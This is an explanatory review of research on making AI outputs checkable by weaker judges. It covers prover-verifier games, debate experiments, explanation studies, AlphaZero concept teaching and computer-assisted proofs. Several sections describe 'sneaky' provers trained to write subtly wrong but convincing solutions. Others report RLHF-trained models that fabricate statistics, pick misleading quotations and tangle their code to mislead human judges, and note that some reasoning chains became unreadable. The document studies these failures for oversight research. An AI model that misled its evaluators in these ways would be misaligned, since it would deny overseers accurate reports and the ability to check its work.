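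| Role | Answer | Reward if *s* is positive | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | *s* | −1 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | *s* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −*s* | −1 |

A helpful prover gets a reward of −1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. An alternative reward that put correctness first worked less well. Under that alternative, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and a very small program could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of the mistakes. Under the rewards in the table, the small program did little better than guessing by the last round.

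The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. An early solution to a problem about lemonade rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The prover's solution is neatly set out, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds that up to four gallons, and gives an answer of $100 each.

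### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. If both statements are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

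The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training new provers that had only the sneaky role and counting how many training steps each needed to defeat the verifier. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until a later round. The researchers acknowledge that these tests cannot rule out a successful attack.

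The main study of human judges collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned whether they had judged correctly. The study excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. It also excluded problems on which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round, so the result applies to problems of medium difficulty for the model.

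The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people judged these less accurately as training went on, which would suggest that mistakes that fool a small verifier also fool people. This finding comes from an earlier pilot study that they call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The main study supports the claim that checkability training makes an honest model's solutions easier for people to judge, but it remains uncertain whether the training protects people from a model that is trying to fool them.

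### How weak the verifier can be

The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, training against the verifier became unstable. One prover trained against such a verifier answered the question about Shawna's father with a long series of phrases about "useful notations" and "naming conventions", and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to follow any correct solution, so the prover gains nothing by writing one clearly.

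A verifier as large as the prover also gave poor results. The provers became accurate, but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. Such a verifier may also be able to follow untidy reasoning that a person cannot. The human judgements for this case come from the flawed pilot study, and the researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have made both the very small and the very large verifiers work.

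These results make it hard to predict how well the method would work for a system far more capable than people. The verifier stands in for a human reader, but nobody knows which size of verifier a human reader resembles. If the gap in ability between a future system and people were as large as the gap between this prover and the smallest verifier, training the system against a verifier as weak as people might produce only nonsense.

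The method also needs a program or a person to establish which training answers are correct. This is easy for school arithmetic, which people can already check, but hard for the outputs for which checkability matters. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on questions with known answers would also give legible answers to other questions, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this. They add that some skills, such as recognising faces, are hard to put into words.

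### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the tax larger than necessary by training a single chain of thought both to help the model find the answer and to help a reader check it. People usually separate these jobs when they solve a hard problem, working on scrap paper first and then writing out a clean version. Kim and Lee tested the same separation in models.

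The solver is first trained to get the right answers, without regard to legibility, and is then kept fixed. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution. In its faithful role, the translator should write a convincing solution that ends with the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A verifier learns to tell solutions with correct answers from those with incorrect ones.

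The change affects the definition of checkability. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right about every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solutions when their answers are correct and reject them when their answers are wrong. Under this definition, a model can count as checkable even if it fails on some problems.

They prove that the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the solutions are checkable. An equilibrium here means that the verifier has chosen the best strategy it can, knowing that the translator will respond in the best way for itself. The argument goes as follows:

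- A verifier that always judges correctly would have no errors, so at an equilibrium the verifier must have no errors either.
- If it failed to accept one of the faithful translator's correct solutions fully, that would count as an error. The solutions are therefore complete.
- If some wrong solution could still earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the verifier would then make an error. The verifier is therefore sound.
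- If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by keeping it, because any output that fits its role earns more than any that does not. The translator is therefore faithful.

The proof sets no limit on how powerful the verifier is, so a verifier that could solve every problem itself could meet these conditions by looking only at the final answer. The translator could then write anything above that answer. The theorem therefore shows that the incentives point in the right direction, but it does not guarantee that the written steps are useful to a reader. That guarantee would require a verifier too weak to find the answers without the steps.

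The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, which has about 7 billion adjustable numbers, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion. The verifier was smaller but came from a newer family of models, so it was not necessarily worse at arithmetic. Kim and Lee trained the models on 16,000 problems from an expanded set of grade-school questions and tested them on 1,024 others.

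| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained roughly as in the OpenAI experiment | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The single prover's accuracy was almost 35 points lower than the solver's. Combining the two jobs may not explain all of that loss. Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method differed from the original in several details, and they point out that the single prover could not reason privately before writing its solution, whereas the solver effectively does this for the translator.

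The accuracy part of the tax therefore disappeared, but this was almost certain once the translator learned to copy the answer. The tax is entirely gone only if the solutions also became easy to check. Kim and Lee did not test that with people, though they report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

One of their examples shows why this is not enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The fully trained translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168, without showing the addition of 42. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps but answers 126. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the one before might prefer the wrong solution, because its answer matches the number just calculated. This is a single example, but it suggests that a verifier's approval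 can reward brevity even when a step that people need is missing.

### What a translation reveals about the solver

A translation need not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee instructed the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward for faithfulness depended only on whether the translation's final answer matched the solver's. The translator could discard the solver's method and write a better argument for the same answer, or make up a plausible argument for an answer the solver had guessed.

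This may not matter for a mathematical claim, because a reader can check a valid proof without knowing how anyone found it, just as they can check the factors of 8051. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility from explainability, by which they mean an account of how the model reasoned.

The solver's actual reasons matter more when the reader can't check the whole argument. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator produces a clear explanation based on her income. If her income does justify the refusal, the explanation supports the decision but gives a false account of how the model made it. The bank would not learn from it that the model will also refuse her neighbours. If the explanation is only plausible, the bank has no reason to think the model used her income at all.

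### Training on approval instead

Checkability training uses known answers to keep the prover from being rewarded just for getting a high score from the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without this safeguard, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to write incorrect solutions that scored well. Training the verifier on these solutions after each round usually made it harder to exploit, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the results.

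*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, examined how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who judge a model's output. RLHF trains the model on a reward that stands in for human approval. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

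Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human judgements during training, because collecting one for every example would have cost too much. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on ratings of answers to similar questions and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared human judgements of answers to 250 questions per task before and after training.

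| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column is the rate *f* at which receivers accept incorrect outputs, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the reward based on similar answers, the judges did worse than chance after training. The judges' effort did not decline. In the reading task they used the full three minutes throughout, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

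The judges' comments and the models' outputs suggest how the judges were misled. Trained models made up statistics, chose misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on tests instead of following the code. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A clearer program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a judge tried.

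### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect may come from faults in the training setup. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that during training on the reading task, the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that average about 5,000. They estimate that this was too little information to answer nearly nine in ten questions. The reward program was given none of the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model's best way to earn reward was therefore to guess persuasively.

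Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but gave both programs the whole passage, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to above 70%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

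They did not repeat the study of human judges, and they retrained a model for only one of the three settings. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards, because people with little time cannot check long documents either, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. This defence is partly convincing. The reading experiments illustrate well that training on a judge's approval can produce persuasive errors when the judge has no access to the facts, but they do not show that ordinary training does the same when the judge can see the relevant text.

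The programming result is more reliable, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think these faults could explain some of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

Training for correctness made solutions harder to judge in the OpenAI experiment, but Wen and colleagues found that when models were wrong, those trained directly on correctness misled people far less often than those trained on the substitute rewards. The two results are compatible because training only for correctness doesn't reward a model for looking right or for being clear, so its mistakes need not be persuasive and its solutions need not be easy to judge.

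### Is the reasoning of newer models readable?

Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often reward correct final answers, much as the OpenAI experiment did with its baseline. The evidence is mixed on whether this training causes the same loss of legibility.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports tests on a collection of reasoning puzzles. On advanced geometry problems, training tended to produce reasoning chains with concrete intermediate results that a reader could check. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, the chains often shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions, without the intermediate grids, even as accuracy improved. Some chains became so vague that, even if the words were readable, a verifier had nothing to check and could learn nothing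 about how the model had reached its answer.

In 2025, Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. He asked DeepSeek's R1 model 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had another model, GPT-4o, grade how illegible the reasoning was. The average grade was 4.3, and 29.4% of the chains scored above 7. Some passages were a jumble of unrelated words in several languages.

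A later test found almost none of this. R1 is freely available, so many companies run it on their own computers, and they can set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company's version of R1. The average grade fell to about 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. This version also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% against 36.6%. Jose replied that this was convincing evidence that faulty setups had contaminated his results, and that his paper did not support some of its claims. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post also reported difficulty reproducing the original figures.

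Not every model writes clearly, though. In nostalgebraist's informal experience, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model is odd but readable at first and soon becomes very hard to follow, and faulty setups don't explain this.

The grades also depend on the reader. One of the three chains that scored 5 in the rerun was marked down partly for using SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of letters. A chemist who knows SMILES might have had no trouble reading it. Jose has heard from others that the grader sometimes gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) specify the reader. They call reasoning legible in this sense if weaker models can understand it, since cheap models may often have to monitor expensive ones.

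### Do unreadable passages help?

Developers could make a model write its reasoning clearly without losing accuracy, unless the model needs the unreadable parts to reach the right answer.

The unreadable text does not seem to have helped R1. About 70% of the most illegible chains in Jose's data led to incorrect answers. Those might have been the hardest questions, but the rerun allows a fairer comparison because it used the same questions. Where Jose's chains were on average highly illegible, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the other version of R1, which wrote readable reasoning. The faulty setup could have caused both the jumbled text and the wrong answers, so the comparison shows that R1 did not need illegible text, but not that the text did harm.

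Jose points out that illegible reasoning could be better than none, even if clear reasoning is better than both. When he generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall relation to correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible reasoning did noticeably better or worse. He still thinks that some of his results show models using illegible text, and that his results for Qwen models depend less on which company runs them, but he is not confident of this. nostalgebraist suspects that the jumbled text was no better than stopping the reasoning where it became unreadable, but did not test this.

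A model may also not need its written reasoning. In the puzzle experiments, models could solve many of the tasks without writing a chain of thought, so training could improve their answers without making the chains more informative. In those cases, a clearer chain would not have to reduce accuracy, but it would be of little use for understanding how the model reached its answer, because the answer did not depend on the chain.

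## Experiments on people who receive advice they cannot fully check

Clear reasoning helps a reader only if it leads her to accept more correct answers or fewer wrong ones. Experimenters have looked for this effect in people who received explanations with a system's advice, judges who listened to two advisers argue, and chess grandmasters who studied a program stronger than themselves.

### Explanations that do not work as a check

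Many earlier studies seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies the system was much better at the task than the people. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people defer more will raise their accuracy in such a test, even if it doesn't help them recognize the system's wrong answers.

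Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. The 1,626 online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. The system got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Workers earned a bonus if they got more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the system.

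Some workers had no help. Others saw the system's answer and its confidence level. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighted words or sentences, and for the logic questions, it was short written arguments.

With beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the system's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, which was better than either the workers or the system alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. When workers also saw the words that most influenced the system's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in the other two tasks either.

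For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the system's answers made workers more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, which is partly why overall accuracy stayed level. Explanations raised both *t*, the rate at which receivers accept correct outputs, and *f*, the rate at which they accept incorrect ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of harm, because wrong advice is less common than right advice. The system was right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about 8. Suppose an explanation raises *t* by 2 percentage points and *f* by 10. On average, a worker then gets 0.84 more of the 42 right and 0.8 fewer of the 8. Her overall score hardly changes, even though she follows wrong advice noticeably more often.

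The book reviews were an exception, with workers who saw an explanation of the system's answer doing about 5% better on the reviews it got wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and so learned to rely on the system less. The workers had a chance to learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right, and people who can never check the advice they receive do not get that feedback.

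Workers also liked explanations more than their results justified. In one version of the logic task, the system showed an argument for one answer when its confidence was high and arguments for its top two answers otherwise. Of the workers who saw this version, 63% found the system's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

The system in this study was a text classifier that could not write arguments, so one of the researchers supplied them for the logic questions, taking explanations of the right answers from the book and making up arguments for the wrong ones. Current language models can write such arguments themselves. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after models had learned to argue for them, which suggests that the problem also affects newer systems.

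### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a different result with mazes. They recruited people in the United States online and asked them which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. In some conditions, the system explained its suggestion by showing a path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

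The experimenters measured over-reliance, which is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, or *f*.

| What the experimenters changed | Participants compared | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted the path in easy and medium mazes | 170 | No clear change |
| Highlighted the path in hard mazes | 170 | Lower |
| Gave the path in words instead of highlighting it, in hard mazes | 170 | Higher, and no better than without an explanation |
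| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, in hard mazes | 15 saw this version | Fell to zero |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct hard maze | 114 | Lower |

The hard mazes were 50 squares wide and 50 high. Finding the way out of one takes a long search, but following a highlighted line is much quicker. In an easy maze, 10 squares by 10, finding the exit takes about as long as inspecting the line, so the explanation saves little time. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as the line, but the reader has to trace them step by step.

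Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. The effect of the bonus supports this. People who over-rely on a system may therefore be saving effort, and may stop over-relying on it when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, highlighting the path reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74 in hard mazes and 0.92 in medium ones. The evidence is less clear for the medium mazes, where the plausible range runs from −0.31 to 2.08, but highlighting may have helped there too.

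The perfect result with blue marking is also less useful than it looks. It comes from 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong suggestions during the test. More importantly, whoever colours the path must already know where it goes through a wall. A program can detect this in a maze, but it could then reject the path before anyone saw it.

### Why the results differ

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, a rule that covers both sets of results. A path through a maze that reaches an exit without crossing a wall is a certificate, because anyone who follows it can see that the exit is right. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit.

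Highlighted words can certify some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly rates a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends in disappointment. The reader can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which the system was supposed to save her from doing.

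Even an inaccurate system can help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of pictures correctly and a system that classifies only 10% correctly but always lets her tell whether it is right. She accepts those 10% and classifies the other 90% herself, so she is right 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% of the time.

They also classified 29 results from published studies. In 21 cases, the explanations did not allow people to verify answers, and people working with the system did not outperform both people alone and the system alone. In five cases, the explanations did allow verification, and the combination did better than either alone. In the other three, including Bansal and colleagues' results, the combination did better even though the explanations did not allow verification. In those three, it also did better when people saw only the answer and its confidence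 score.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments. They propose one such test, in which the system identifies which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. They predict that showing one path will not help much but that showing the shortest path to each exit will. The second prediction seems doubtful, because a person could compare the three lengths but would still have to trust the system that no shorter paths exist.

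The maze results also suggest that people need a reason to use a check, such as a large saving in effort or a reward for getting the answer right. A path through an easy maze is as good a certificate as a path through a hard one, but it did not reduce over-reliance. An explanation that does not allow a check may still influence people. In the beer review experiment, such explanations made the system's answers more persuasive.

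Many of the tasks in Fok and Weld's collection leave little room for improvement. For example, several studies asked people to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Nothing in a defendant's file can settle that question, so no explanation drawn from the file can let people verify the answer.

### Debates in which the judge has not read the text

A second adviser can point out what the first omitted, such as the disappointed ending of a film review. The theoretical case for debate assumes skilled debaters and a judge who can settle the last disputed point. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a test of debate with people, in which some of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team.

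The debates were about difficult reading-comprehension questions on long passages. The judges had not read the passages and saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. For comparison, judges also questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultations, and the debates were shorter.

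The experimenters also replaced the human debaters and consultants with AI systems, which at the time argued less well. Judges did better with human debaters than with AI debaters, but worse with human consultants than with AI consultants. The consultant result makes sense because a skilled consultant who argues for a wrong answer has no opponent to expose the weak points. If the pattern continues beyond human skill, a single adviser will become more dangerous as it gets better at arguing, and debate will become more reliable. But comparing people with less skilled AI systems gives only weak evidence about systems that argue better than people.

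A consultant who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. If an ordinary adviser is right 95% of the time, a client who always believes him does better than a judge who picks the right side in 84% of debates. Debate would still help that client if it identified the few cases in which the adviser is wrong, but the comparison with consultancy did not test this.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate the answers to reading questions of the same kind. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

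The judges in these experiments mainly lacked information, and with enough time they could have read the passage and worked out most of the answers. Debaters could supply some of that information by quoting the passage. A quotation is close to a certificate, because software can confirm that the words appear in the passage. An opponent who has read the passage can also reply by quoting any omitted sentence that changes the quotation's meaning, which helps because software cannot easily check whether a quotation is representative.

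### Debates in which the judge lacks the skill

A judge may instead have a complete proof in front of him but be unable to follow it. Quoting from it will not help, because he already has the text. An opponent can point to a false step, but the judge still has to understand that step well enough to see that it is false.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied gaps in both information and ability, using weaker AI models as judges and stronger ones as debaters. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a consultant randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone on reading questions when the judge did not have the text. The results of that comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information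 as the debaters but less ability.

These judges were models, so people might gain more or less from the same debates. The human evidence on gaps in ability includes physics debates in which Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments. The researchers used those debates to develop rules for debate and did not run them as a controlled experiment, so the debates show that the problem can occur but not how often.

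Being able to ask questions may also matter. In Fok and Weld's collection, one study gave people fixed arguments about a long document and found no complementary performance. Two others let people interact with the system while answering multiple-choice questions, and found it. The tasks and systems also differed, so interaction may not have caused the difference, but people who can ask about a step they don't understand have a better chance of checking it.

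### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

A judge who picks the right side in a debate may learn nothing about the subject, but teaching could close the gap in knowledge. Kim's talk described a test in which grandmasters studied concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which first appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023.

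AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and compares them using a neural network, which turns each position into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, *v*, one for each number in a list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rejected. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the list of numbers after move *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for the list at the same point in the rejected one. They looked for weights such that

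*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

The concept then scores at least as high throughout the preferred line. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most of the weights to zero and leave only those that matter.

The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero had probably learned any idea that explained the disagreement late in training.

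The researchers also looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human ones. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmasters' games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied before they entered the network. This evidence is indirect, because a new pattern in the network's numbers may not be a useful idea.

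### A program as the first pupil

A set of weights may describe an idea that every strong player knows, or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested each candidate on another program before showing anything to a person. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others.

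Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so Schut and colleagues trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those pupils improved much less than the ones trained on examples of the concepts. For the concepts the researchers illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought a pupil to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

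This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the remaining candidates with patterns from human games and removed the 27.1% that did not seem new. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

No person took part in this stage, and some of the candidates may never have been useful ideas, so 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people cannot learn. Schut and colleagues also attribute the figure to their rule that the pupil had to know little about the concept at the start.

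Because of the filter, the grandmasters saw only ideas that a program had been able to learn from examples, so their scores do not show how well people would have handled the others. A person might still be unable to learn an idea that the program learned, because the program was an earlier version of its teacher and processed positions in the same way.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between a test before the players studied AlphaZero's moves and a test afterwards. They never named the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

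| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

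The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (how much an average would typically vary by chance) of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gain. But if the 13 concepts count as separate observations, their figures imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still more than twice that, so it is probably real, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

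It is harder to establish whether the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, although they made that comparison when the pupils were programs. The last puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as to look for slow or unnatural moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. This is reasonable, but a control group would have tested it.

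In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved forward, weakening the king's defences. White's later queen sacrifice works because the pawn has moved, and would otherwise lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions and two of the four afterwards.

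The scores are evidence only that the players could use the concepts. The evidence that they could also explain why the concepts work comes from their comments, some of which are specific. One grandmaster explained which enemy move a quiet queen move prevented, which pawn it protected and which pawn advance it prepared. The researchers also describe the concepts, but they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture them and say it is not immediately clear what two puzzles on the same concept have in common.

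The players drew on years of experience to make sense of AlphaZero's moves, so a club player might learn nothing from the same lines.

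## Proofs that mathematicians accept without being able to follow them

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, whereas a chess player can use a winning move without being able to explain it. Since 1976, mathematicians have had to decide how to treat proofs that settle a question but that nobody can read and check from beginning to end. In 2026, AI systems began to produce such proofs faster than people could study them.

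### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a new proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed two things:

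- The smallest map that needs five colours must contain at least one arrangement on the list.
- It cannot contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a certain smaller map would then lead to a four-colouring of the whole map.

Appel and Haken proved that no map needs five colours to give neighbouring regions different colours. The first part of their proof lists arrangements of regions and shows that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them. The second part shows that such a map could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. Appel and Haken worked out the first part largely by hand, but the second took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it on paper.

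In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if a mathematician can go through it and check it as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable, so anyone who accepted it was relying partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly. Tymoczko argued that accepting it would change what mathematicians mean by "proof". He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results that the others can check, then announces some whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they accept these because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

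Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. A calculation is a proof if every step follows, whether or not anyone can survey it. Mathematicians needed to survey proofs because they had no other way to find out whether the steps followed, and the computer gave them another.

Teller's reply is convincing about correctness. But someone who works through a proof may also learn why the theorem is true, which she cannot learn from a computer's confirmation. The Fields medalist William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy came from a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

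In 1997, four mathematicians published a simpler proof of the four color theorem, which still relied on a computer to check 633 arrangements of regions. They remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully checked even the handwritten part of the original proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, with every step written in a computer language so that a program could check it.

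### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls fills more space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

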